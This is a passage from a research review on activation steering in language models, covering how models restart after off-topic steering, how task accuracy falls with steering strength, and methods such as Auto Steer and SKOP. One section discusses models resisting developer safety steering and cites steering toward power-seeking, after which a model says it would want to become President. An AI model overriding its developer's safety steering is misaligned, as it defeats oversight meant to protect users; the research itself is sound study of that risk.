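The researchers also looked for internal features that help produce restarts. They paired each of the 38 questions with its normal answer and then with an answer to a different question, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Holding all 26 at zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while first attempts scored about the same. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce either rate.

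This is reasonable evidence that the features contribute to recovery, but they don't all act as error detectors. Eight of the 26 were on average more active when the answer matched the question. On 20 new questions, removing only those eight lowered the rate of successful recovery from 5.0% to 2.9%, and removing only the other 18 lowered it to 3.3%. Removing all 26 lowered it less, to 3.8%. With about 239 replies per condition, each rate represents only seven to twelve recoveries, too few to tell whether the sets differ in their effect.

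The result is compatible with the model's off-topic text triggering the restart, since the model needs some internal process to recognise that the text is off topic. In replies that recovered, the 26 features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in replies that were correct from the start. After the restart, their activity fell, but was still 2.1 times as high as in the replies that were correct from the start.

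### Instructions and training

One added sentence had a much larger effect than removing the features. It told the model to stop and force itself back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. In Llama-3.3-70B, this instruction raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of replies and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model started over more often, but its first attempts were no better, and about half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the instruction raised successful recoveries from 0.4% to 2.2%.

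Fine-tuning led to a similar result. McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that wandered off topic, admitted the error and started again. One answer about adding fractions turned to Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. They mixed these answers with normal ones to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, varying the share of wandering answers from 10% to 90%. In the wandering answers, they trained the model only on the part from the admission onward, so that it would not learn to wander.

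The model restarted more often under steering when its training contained more of these examples. Successful recoveries reached 18.3%, but only because the model made more attempts, as the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The model may have learned the wording of a correction without learning how to improve its answer, or the continued steering may limit the quality of any second attempt. Training with steering switched on might help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not try it.

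### Recovery without an announcement

The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the 3.8% leaves out replies that drift back to the question without comment. The researchers built a second judge to find these, but it was unreliable. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to the replies that the second judge had scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery, and some of those replies had never left the topic.

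A study of inserted text suggests that counting restarts could easily miss a change of course. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted arguments against a model's usual preferences into its own replies. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 continued from a paragraph praising blockbuster games by saying it would lean toward indie games, without calling the paragraph a mistake. When the inserted text was a complete earlier answer, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of trials while still identifying the text as its own when asked. Across eight models, the ability to detect inserted text was only weakly related to resisting it.

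Detecting steering does not by itself enable a model to resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to report when someone had injected a concept into their activations. The trained models became easier to steer toward wrong answers on factual questions. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of such steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. One reason is that strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

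Some correction may take place before the model writes a word. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, inserted artificial activations into three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. As these activations passed through further layers, they came to behave more like activations from ordinary text. This could help to explain why steered models remain coherent, but a model can be coherent without returning to the task. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, steering a single token's activation into the region typical of refusals made the model refuse a harmless request. The later layers would not be expected to undo that change, because a refusal is an ordinary kind of reply.

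### Whether larger models resist more

McKenzie and colleagues' comparison of five models cannot show that size causes resistance to steering, because Llama-3.3-70B, the largest, also differed from the others in its training and in where it was steered. They steered it about 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% for the smaller models, which left more layers to correct the disturbance. They chose that layer partly because it produced clearer recoveries.

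Other evidence on model size is mixed, and most of it concerns how well steering works, not whether a model recovers. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compared OLMo-7B with OLMo-32B in 16 combinations of dataset and steering method. On a measure that combined success, coherence and diversity, the smaller model did significantly better in eight combinations and the larger one in two. But in the Pythia family, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 of 23 in the 160-million-parameter model to 9 of 23 in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

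The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites the recovery in Llama-3.3-70B as a warning and argues that, as models improve, there will be a narrower range of steering strengths that last without damaging the model. The post describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models call a caracara, a kind of falcon, an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

This small test used one simple method and only a few questions. In the post's comments, the author attributed the result mostly to larger models storing facts more redundantly, which would be a different mechanism from restarting. One commenter reported no clear limit with size when steering Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters with another method.

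No other group appears to have repeated the ESR experiment. It also did not include reasoning models, which are trained to reason before they answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) offers only limited evidence about these models. It had little success in changing one reasoning model's final answers by steering, but this may have been due to a problem with its method.

### When resistance protects the wrong thing

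Recovery is useful to a user who wants to know how to calculate probability, and it could limit the damage if an attacker tampered with a model's activations. But a developer may steer a model toward honesty or away from harmful content, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that the model cannot distinguish beneficial steering from hostile steering. If a user asked for something dangerous, returning to the task would mean the safety measure had failed. An instruction to stay on track might then weaken the developer's steering.

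Nobody has shown this for ESR, and the experiment's design gives some reason to expect less resistance to safety steering. The restarts depended largely on text that was visibly off topic. A refusal or a flattering answer still addresses the request, so it is a weaker cue that something has gone wrong. McKenzie and colleagues also excluded abstract features, and one of their examples was a label about diplomatically rejecting a user's request. Their 3.8% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would overcome a refusal vector. They list safety-relevant steering as an open question, and AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* reports that a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute is funding further work on ESR.

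## How task accuracy falls as steering gets stronger

Since even Llama-3.3-70B seldom recovered from off-topic steering, a developer can't rely on a model to recover and has to limit the damage, mainly by choosing the steering strength. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argued mathematically for moderate steering in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. They predict that alignment at first rises roughly in proportion to strength, while accuracy on unrelated questions falls with the square of the strength. Because squaring a small number makes it smaller, weak steering could bring much of the benefit with little loss of accuracy.

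### A linear gain and a quadratic loss

Wolf and colleagues give each steering vector a length of 1, multiply it by a strength r and add it at many layers. They measure alignment, B, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. B₀ is its value without steering. The alignment theorem sets a minimum:

B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and arctanh is its inverse. λ is the amount by which the last layer's activation changes for each unit of r. Each unit of that change raises the score of every aligned answer, relative to every misaligned one, by at least Δ. Since arctanh B is half the log-odds of an aligned answer, the theorem guarantees a minimum shift in the log-odds that grows linearly with strength, much like the shift in the belief-dynamics model. The proof yields Δλ/2 where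 the theorem has Δλ, which halves the slope but keeps the growth linear.

The accuracy theorem sets a maximum for P, the probability of the correct answer, which starts at P₀:

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · k · (1 + c²r²/2)]

Here c combines several constants and is larger when a unit of steering spreads the candidate answers' scores more widely. The constant k describes how tight the limit is.

Averaging over wrong answers makes the accuracy loss grow with the square of the steering strength. Suppose steering raises the score of one wrong answer by x and lowers the score of an equally likely wrong answer by x, both relative to the correct answer. Softmax multiplies their weights by e^x and e^(−x), which add up to about 2 + x² when x is small. The terms proportional to x cancel, so the combined weight of the wrong answers rises slightly, in proportion to x².

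Both theorems assume that the last layer's activation changes in proportion to r, which was approximately true of Llama 2 13B at small strengths. The alignment theorem also needs the margin Δ to exist, although a relaxed version lets a few improbable answers fall on the wrong side. The accuracy theorem assumes that the question is unrelated to the steering objective, so that steering raises or lowers the scores of the most likely answers at random.

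As an invented example, suppose the model answers correctly with probability 0.9, B₀ is −0.5, and Δλ, k and c all equal 1. The maximum accuracy is then 0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1(1 + r²/2)].

| Strength r | Minimum alignment | Maximum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

Raising r from 0 to 1 improves the minimum alignment by 0.92 and lowers the maximum accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Raising it from 2 to 3 improves alignment by only 0.09 and lowers accuracy by another 13 points.

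Setting k to 1 makes the theorem look stronger than it is, because its definition keeps k at or below 0.5. With k = 0.5, the maximum starts at 0.95, which is higher than the model's actual accuracy, and it drops below 0.90 only when r exceeds 1.4. At r = 3 it is 0.77. Measurements are also needed to show that weak steering does little harm, because accuracy could fall sharply as soon as steering begins and still stay below the maximum.

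The limit also does not apply to every question. With T candidate answers, it holds with probability 1 − 2/T, which is one half on a four-option test. Otherwise, steering happens to push the correct answer above all the others or below all of them, and its probability approaches 1 or 0, respectively, as steering gets stronger. Averaged over many questions, accuracy under very strong steering is at most the rate of random guessing, or 25% with four options.

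### When the push is not random

In a direct conflict, steering favours a particular wrong answer by design, so the terms proportional to x no longer cancel. An appendix to Wolf and colleagues' paper contains the necessary formula, for the case in which every wrong answer happens to gain on the correct one:

P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · e^(gr)]

The constant g is the average gain of the wrong answers per unit of strength. When r is small, this limit falls by about P₀(1 − P₀)gr, which is proportional to r. The loss can therefore be linear in r from the start, which largely removes the advantage of using a small strength.

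In an example with two possible answers, the model again gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 before steering. In a direct conflict, steering always lowers the log-odds of the correct answer, while on unrelated questions it lowers them half the time and raises them by the same amount the other half.

| Size of the shift in log-odds | Average accuracy, unrelated questions | Accuracy, direct conflict |
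|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 89.1% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 76.7% | 54.9% |

Doubling the shift from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the loss on unrelated questions, from 0.9 to 3.6 points. In the direct conflict, the loss is already 5.5 points at a shift of 0.5 and somewhat more than doubles at 1. The average for unrelated questions combines large increases and large decreases. At a shift of 1, the probability of the correct answer is 96% on half of these questions and 77% on the rest.

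When the steering objective agrees with the task, the first-order term raises accuracy. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes steering meant to improve reasoning. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, accuracy on GSM8K and on a test of common-sense questions rose with strength at first and began to fall at 0.5, the highest setting. The best strength was therefore above zero, whereas for unrelated questions it should in theory be at or near zero.

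Even when a steering objective is unrelated in meaning to a question, its effect on the answer may not be random. The model steered toward power-seeking repeatedly made the same mistake on arithmetic problems, whereas random pushes would have produced more varied errors. So a developer can't assume a quadratic loss just because the objective and the task seem unrelated.

### What Llama 2 showed

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model, which had no safety training, toward harmlessness and away from racism, and steered the chat model toward harmful compliance and racism. They then applied the same vectors while the models answered 100 MMLU questions per subject, in subjects such as international law and medical genetics. They measured accuracy as the probability of the correct letter among the four options.

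A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to turn each behaviour score from negative to positive, and the researchers judged the accuracy loss at that strength "not too great". On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the chat model did best near zero strength and worse with steering in either direction, so the pattern also holds for answers of many tokens.

The researchers also tested the randomness assumption directly by measuring how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely answers to each question relative to the correct answer's score. The changes were roughly normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to r. Estimates of c from this spread ranged from 0.1 to 0.4, while fitting the theorem to the accuracy curves gave 0.33 to 0.66.

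The measured scatter is good evidence for the theory. The accuracy curves are weaker evidence, because any smooth curve that peaks at zero looks like a parabola near the peak, whatever causes the decline, and the researchers chose c to fit the data. The two ranges for c also overlap only slightly. It is reasonably clear that weak steering did little harm to these models' accuracy on unrelated questions, but not that accuracy falls according to this equation at the strengths developers use.

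### Auto Steer and the cost of a default setting

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at the strength Goodfire recommends. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be funny", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the sparse autoencoder features that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values.

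The researchers tested 14 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. They asked the models to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored each reply out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour. The prompting baseline added the behaviour's description to the question.

| | Unsteered | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
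|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8B | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Coherence, 8B | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour, 8B | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Accuracy, 70B | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Coherence, 70B | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Behaviour, 70B | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

In the paper's main comparison, accuracy falls from 66% with prompting to 46% with Auto Steer in the smaller model, and from 87% to 73% in the larger one. Compared with the unsteered models, the losses are slightly smaller, at about 18 and 12 points.

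Prompting did not reduce accuracy, which suggests that a model can be funny or supportive and still choose the right option. But this may be partly because prompting changed the behaviour very little. In the 8B model, combining prompting with Auto Steer produced more of the behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and higher accuracy, so the amount of behaviour alone doesn't determine how much accuracy is lost.

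Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the behaviour. In the 8B model, steering toward concise, diplomatic or persuasive answers left accuracy at about 61%, while steering toward humour reduced it to 32%, emotional language to 33% and an educational tone to 25%. Steering toward behaviours that the unsteered model already showed in academic answers, such as diplomacy, tended to lower accuracy only a little, and steering toward those it rarely showed, such as humour, tended to lower it much more. In the 70B model, steering toward a motivational tone lowered accuracy to 36%.

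Some of the lost accuracy came from replies without a valid answer tag, which counted as wrong and were often incoherent. The least coherent replies were right 30% to 35% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for the most coherent. But coherence and accuracy correlated at only about 0.3 across individual replies, so a fluent steered answer can still be wrong.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only one strength, so their results can't show whether a weaker setting would have kept the behaviour without lowering accuracy. This also limits the comparison between models, because the default strength may have been greater relative to the 8B model's activations.

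### Losing the topic

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured whether a steered model still addresses an open-ended question, which MMLU does not measure. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, added the steering vectors at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. The relevance score penalised digressions and invented facts.

Steered replies averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Prompting scored 78.6 for relevance with the same model and 82.4 with a GPT-4 model, and about 88 for coherence with both. Relevance fell steeply as steering got stronger, so the steered averages, which cover all trials, depend on which multipliers the trials used.

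Steering multipliers ranged from 1 to 20. Coherence and relevance declined throughout this range and approached zero at high settings. The behaviour itself became stronger only up to a low or moderate multiplier and then weakened. Past that peak, stronger steering worsens both task performance and the behaviour, so there is no longer a trade-off between them. Wolf and colleagues' alignment theorem doesn't predict the decline because it compares only aligned and misaligned answers and doesn't account for replies that are neither.

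The type of behaviour mattered as well:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

These scores measure how well the model showed the behaviour, not whether its replies were relevant. Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. In their account, a vector can make a model more agreeable but cannot supply Marie Curie's biography. Consistent with this, replies steered toward public figures also lost quality early as the multiplier rose. However, in the sweep over multipliers, personas and formatting cues peaked highest and personality traits peaked lower, the reverse of what the table suggests. The study also used a single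 layer, which may have suited some types of behaviour better than others.

With small sets of contrast examples for the vegan persona, performance peaked at a low multiplier, while larger sets allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Averaging more pairs probably removes accidental differences from the vector, such as the arithmetic component in the toy example, so more of the steering goes into the intended behaviour.

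### Persona vectors during use and during training

Bas and Novak followed the persona-vector method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method automatically turns a written description of a trait, such as "evil", into a mean-difference vector (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A developer can apply the vector during use or fine-tuning.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that MMLU accuracy fell as steering with a vector for "evil" got stronger, and describes the decline as inevitable. The quadratic theory is meant to cover cases like this, where the steering objective has no obvious connection to MMLU's academic questions.

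Developers can also apply a steering vector during training, when the training data would push the model toward an unwanted trait. If the vector already supplies that push, the model doesn't have to change its weights in the same direction to fit the data. The developer can then remove the vector before the model is used. Any lost accuracy would have to come from what the model learned during training, so accuracy curves from steering a model in use don't predict it.

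Wolf and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect training to reduce task accuracy less than steering does. They argue that fine-tuning makes many small changes that serve several behaviours, whereas steering takes one large step in one direction, which shifts the scores of unrelated answers by varying amounts. They did not test this argument, and it concerns fine-tuning in general, not training with a persona vector.

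### Control against quality in written work

Summaries are a more practical test because the reader wants a particular tone or topic but also expects the facts to match the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The steering objectives were a topic, positive or negative sentiment, simpler language and toxicity, with multipliers from −5 to 5.

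Steering worked well for sentiment, topic and readability. In Llama 3 8B, steering for sentiment with multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 hardly affected the overlap with human-written summaries, but quality fell continuously outside that range. In all the models, multipliers beyond 2 in either direction substantially reduced quality, though less so in the larger models.

As steering got stronger, the model first invented facts that suited the steering objective, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then, at higher strengths, repeated words associated with the steering direction. The invented facts are easier to miss than the repetition, because they can appear in a fluent summary that otherwise resembles the source. They also conflict directly with the task, which is to report what the article says. Steering for readability caused fewer inventions, because simpler words don't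 require different facts.

Steering Llama 3 8B toward toxicity worked against the model's training. Toxic language appeared only at multipliers of 2 or more, but the quality of the summaries was already falling at multipliers above 1. Moderate steering is attractive when the behaviour appears before quality falls, but here the user would lose quality before the developer gained any of the behaviour.

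Prompting left quality almost unchanged but gave weaker control than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3 1B averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering alone raised the average to 0.20 at a multiplier of 1 and to 0.79 at 2. The two methods were about equally effective in larger models.

Combining steering with prompting gave Braun and colleagues the best balance overall. In Gemma 3 12B, a multiplier of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as far as a multiplier of 1.5 alone. The combination caused more damage than steering alone at the same multiplier, so the benefit comes from being able to use a weaker vector. Adding a prompt to Auto Steer in the 8B model also improved both the behaviour and the accuracy.

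### Preferences that suit some tasks better than others

A strength that works well on one task can be too weak or too strong on another. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for writing preferences such as a formal tone, rhyme or the style of a tweet. They tuned each vector's layer and multiplier on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, choosing the settings that expressed the preference most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. They then applied the vectors while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and emails.

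Bullet points, step-by-step structure and formal tone were among the most effective preferences in both models during tuning. Rhyme, screenplay format and third-person perspective were among the least effective. On the new tasks, many preferences became weaker, especially in summaries. Second-person narrative and structure with headers transferred poorly, but tweet style became much stronger.

The researchers conclude that transfer depends on how natural the style is in the target task. Summaries are usually impersonal, so addressing the reader as "you" goes against the form, while a tweet is already a kind of summary. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure naturalness separately. They also used different judges and scales for the short questions and the writing tasks, which could account for some of the gaps. They scored only style and coherence, so the results show how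 much of the behaviour survives on a new task, but not how many facts the summaries got wrong.

Using several vectors at once lowered the safe strength further. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector's strength so that, where possible, the output stayed coherent when that vector was used alone. When they applied two vectors to Qwen at separate layers, average coherence was 40.5. Scaling the vectors to the same length and averaging them at one layer raised coherence to as much as 97.0, but expression of the two styles fell 40 points below its level with each vector alone. A developer who wants a model to be both formal and concise can't simply reuse the strengths that worked for each style separately.

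### Why some studies find almost no loss

Steering hardly affected accuracy in other studies. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used preference optimisation to train each vector so that adding it made a desired reply more likely relative to its opposite, and subtracting it did the reverse. They tested four persona vectors in Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,710 MMLU questions. Accuracy was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with multipliers of −1 and 1. With a sample this size, the researchers could not rule out a loss of a point or two, but they would have detected one as large as Auto Steer's.

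Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, found a similarly small drop in accuracy. They used steering to change how much Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's moral judgments shift when the details of a dilemma change, such as when a stranger becomes a family member. The model lost 1 to 3 points on MMLU, HellaSwag and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. After adding the vector, they rescaled each activation to its original length, which keeps it from growing with the multiplier.

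*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) also describes changes in accuracy as minimal. They were typically below 5% on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but the largest reported were 8.5 and 12.3, which a developer might not consider minimal.

Cao and colleagues tested persona vectors on MMLU only up to a multiplier of 1. At that strength, steering raised the average power-seeking rating from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model gave a noncommittal answer when asked whether it would like to become President of the United States. At a multiplier of 2, the model said it definitely would, but its MMLU accuracy at that strength remains unknown.

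Multipliers are even harder to compare across models. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) measured average activation lengths of 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, 267 in Qwen2.5-7B and 403 in Gemma-2-9B at the layers they steered. A vector of length 10 would be longer than the average activation in the Llama model but only about 4% of the average length in the Qwen model. If accuracy stays flat as the multiplier rises from 0 to 10, the model could therefore be robust, or the steering could have been very weak.

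**How researchers choose the strength.** Sprejer and colleagues used a vendor's default strength. Subbiah and colleagues searched for the strongest effect that kept the text coherent, which excludes the worst damage in advance. Bhandari and Wade, who studied how compressing a model's weights affects steering, started with the strength that achieved half the maximum effect. If that lowered the uncompressed model's GSM8K score by more than 10 points, they tried 40% and then 30% of the maximum, and excluded the run if all three lowered the score too much. This makes sense for comparing compressed and uncompressed models, but the small drops that remain are little evidence of how much steering usually lowers accuracy.

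The steering method affects task accuracy even when researchers choose the strength carefully. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three methods in Llama-3.3-70B. At the selected strengths, one method kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the unsteered score when steering toward either honesty or compassion. Another largely preserved accuracy when steering toward compassion but lost 16 points when steering toward honesty. This second method used a boundary between honest and dishonest activations, and neutral text fell on the dishonest side, so the method steered harmless questions too strongly.

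**Multiple choice and free text.** On a standard MMLU question, the model chooses a letter after one pass, so a vector added only at the last token acts once. In a written answer, it acts again at every new token. Bhandari and Wade found that MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried when they steered only the last position, but fell from 80% to 36% when they steered all positions.

This is the clearest explanation for a flat MMLU curve, but it doesn't account for every null result, since Cao and colleagues added their vectors at every token. It also helps explain why Auto Steer lowered accuracy so much on the same benchmark. Sprejer and colleagues asked for written reasoning, so the steering could interfere hundreds of times before the model chose a letter.

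Long answers can also fail abruptly. When Bhandari and Wade steered four models toward shorter reasoning, the text shortened by 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the replies suddenly failed. Steering toward longer reasoning had a more gradual effect until the models ran on to the length limit and collapsed. A quadratic curve fitted to results from weak steering would not have predicted either failure.

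*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models to judge an argument's logic regardless of whether its content was believable. As steering got stronger, accuracy on factual questions fell sharply, while accuracy on formal logic was often less affected. The steering was meant to suppress content, which factual questions need and formal logic often doesn't. Averaging accuracy over both kinds of question could make the loss look moderate and general, even though most of it was in factual recall.

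Some of the drop in accuracy comes from changes in how the model formats its answers. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector, mostly preserved accuracy on a set of short benchmarks and sometimes improved it. In one range of angles, scores fell on all the benchmarks, but on the arithmetic test the model often still produced the right answer, and the score was highly sensitive to how the model formatted it. Bhandari and Wade likewise had to rescore their GSM8K results after finding an error in the program that extracted the answers. Reading a sample of the replies marked wrong would show whether steering had damaged the arithmetic or only the format.

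## Where in the network the damage arises and how to avoid it

Weaker steering interferes less with the task but also produces less of the intended behaviour. A developer can also keep the steering strength the same and restrict where the vector acts, which requires knowing how the damage arises. Luo and colleagues, whose steered model failed to account for the price of Ashley's pizza delivery, give the most detailed explanation.

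### How steering moves attention off the facts

Their account concerns query steering, which uses attention-query vectors. When a head matches the current token's query q with a token's key k, the score is q · k / √d′, where d′ is the number of entries in each vector, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Adding a steering vector r with strength λ to the query changes the score of token j by:

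λ(r · k_j) / √d′

If this amount were the same for every token, attention would stay as it was, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For the same reason, *DISCO* proves that adding one vector to all the keys has no effect on attention. Query steering matters because it changes the gap between two tokens, i and j, by:

λ r · (k_i − k_j) / √d′

Tokens whose keys align better with r gain attention at the expense of the others, whether or not they matter to the question.

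Suppose a head's keys have two entries. For simplicity, this example sets λ to 1 and omits the division by √d′. In the pizza problem, "15" has the key (3, 1), "tip" has (3, −1) and "the" has (0, 0). The query is (1, 0), so the scores are 3, 3 and 0. Softmax gives "15" and "tip" 48.8% of the attention each and "the" 2.4%. Adding the steering vector (−1.5, 0.5) to the query changes the scores to −1, −2 and 0, so "15" gets 24.5% of the attention, "tip" 9.0% and "the" 66.5%.

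The head's output mixes the tokens' values in these proportions, so two thirds of it now comes from "the". If many heads lose the price in this way, later layers have little information about it to use in the calculation, and a claim that the price is missing becomes a more likely continuation. Luo and colleagues steered every head in every layer, so such losses could add up. Attention is also computed anew at each token, which may explain why one steered reply halves a fast car's speed of 60 miles an hour to get a slow car's speed, but then includes a claim that the fast car's speed is unknown.

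To measure the effect, the researchers defined a head's focus tokens as the smallest set that receives 80% of its attention, and the tail as the remaining tokens. In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. The researchers then applied the power-seeking vector at λ = 4 and checked each head at each generated token. In 31% of cases, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of attention, and in 10% they lost at least 25.

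A query can only affect attention weights, so any damage from query steering must start with a change in attention. The experiments had to show which of these changes cause the damage, and whether a developer can prevent them without losing the steered behaviour.

### Why removing all the rerouting fails

The simplest remedy is to remove every part of r that changes the gaps between scores. In the toy example, the keys differ in both dimensions, so this would remove the entire steering vector. Real heads have many more dimensions, and their keys vary mostly along a few of them, so part of the vector could remain.

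Luo and colleagues removed the main directions along which keys vary. Accuracy on other tasks recovered, but removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variance eliminated most of the steering toward truthfulness. Query steering works by rerouting attention, so a developer has to allow some rerouting.

### Blocking only the harmful shifts

Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), tries to stop attention from moving between focus and tail tokens while letting it move within each group. It first runs the unsteered model on 4,000 examples, a quarter of them from GSM8K and the rest from tests of instruction following, physical common sense and reading. It then prepares each head's vector in four steps:

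1. Identify the focus and tail tokens at each point in the text, and subtract the keys of tail tokens from those of focus tokens.
2. Multiply each difference Δk by its own transpose and average the results, which gives the matrix Σ = mean(Δk Δkᵀ). Its largest eigenvalues belong to the directions in which focus and tail keys differ most.
3. Remove from r the smallest number of these directions that together account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues.
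4. Calculate the head's risk, rᵀΣr / |r|², which measures how strongly the original vector disturbs the balance between focus and tail. Use the reduced vector in the riskiest 20% of heads and the original one in the rest.

In the toy example, "15" and "tip" are the focus tokens, and their keys differ from that of "the" by (3, 1) and (3, −1). The average square of these differences is 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and the cross terms cancel. The first dimension therefore accounts for exactly 90% of the total, and SKOP removes it from the steering vector, which shrinks from (−1.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). The scores are then 3.5 for "15", 2.5 for "tip" and 0 for "the", so the tokens receive 71.5%, 26.3% and 2.2% of the attention.

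The two focus tokens together keep about 98% of the attention, but the head's output still changes because attention shifts between them. Luo and colleagues suspect that this shift produces most of the steering that remains, but they have not isolated its effect. It could also harm a task that needs the token that loses attention.

On real prompts, focus tokens lost at least 10 points of attention in 10% of cases with SKOP, down from 31%. They lost at least 25 points in 1% of cases, down from 10%.

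### How much accuracy SKOP preserves

The main experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness. A judge model rated the first three from 1 to 4, and TruthfulQA measured the fourth. The accuracy tests included IFBench, which checks whether a model follows the same general kind of instructions as those in IFEval. In the table, the first four numeric columns show accuracy averaged over the four steering objectives, and the last four show how well each method steered.

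| Method and where it acts | GSM8K | ARC | HellaSwag | IFBench | TruthfulQA | Power | Wealth | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 75.2 | 66.3 | 70.5 | 26.2 | 46.1 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.94 |
| LoRA (fine-tuned weights) | 29.0 | 38.5 | 52.6 | 16.8 | 55.4 | 2.31 | 1.89 | 2.68 |
| CAA (residual stream) | 14.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 14.5 | 76.8 | 2.49 | 2.10 | 2.79 |
| ITI (head outputs) | 20.6 | 29.1 | 45.2 | 10.5 | 66.8 | 2.59 | 2.14 | 2.60 |
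| DISCO-Q (queries) | 22.5 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 11.5 | 66.1 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 3.22 |
| Comm Steer (attention input) | 10.2 | 15.8 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 81.6 | 2.91 | 2.25 | 3.01 |
| Angular Steering (rotation) | 60.5 | 59.2 | 59.7 | 19.5 | 56.9 | 2.13 | 2.04 | 2.18 |
| CAST (gated, residual stream) | 41.8 | 40.5 | 55.0 | 18.2 | 58.2 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 2.28 |
| SADI (input-dependent, head outputs) | 58.6 | 48.8 | 58.8 | 15.5 | 75.9 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 2.49 |
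| SKOP (queries) | 66.6 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 25.0 | 65.9 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 3.19 |

SKOP steered almost as strongly as DISCO-Q, the plain version of query steering, but the model scored 66.6 on GSM8K with SKOP and 22.5 with DISCO-Q. It scored 14.0 with CAA, though CAA made it considerably more truthful than SKOP did. On Gemma-9B-IT, GSM8K accuracy was 79.0 without steering, 20.4 with DISCO-Q and 66.4 with SKOP.

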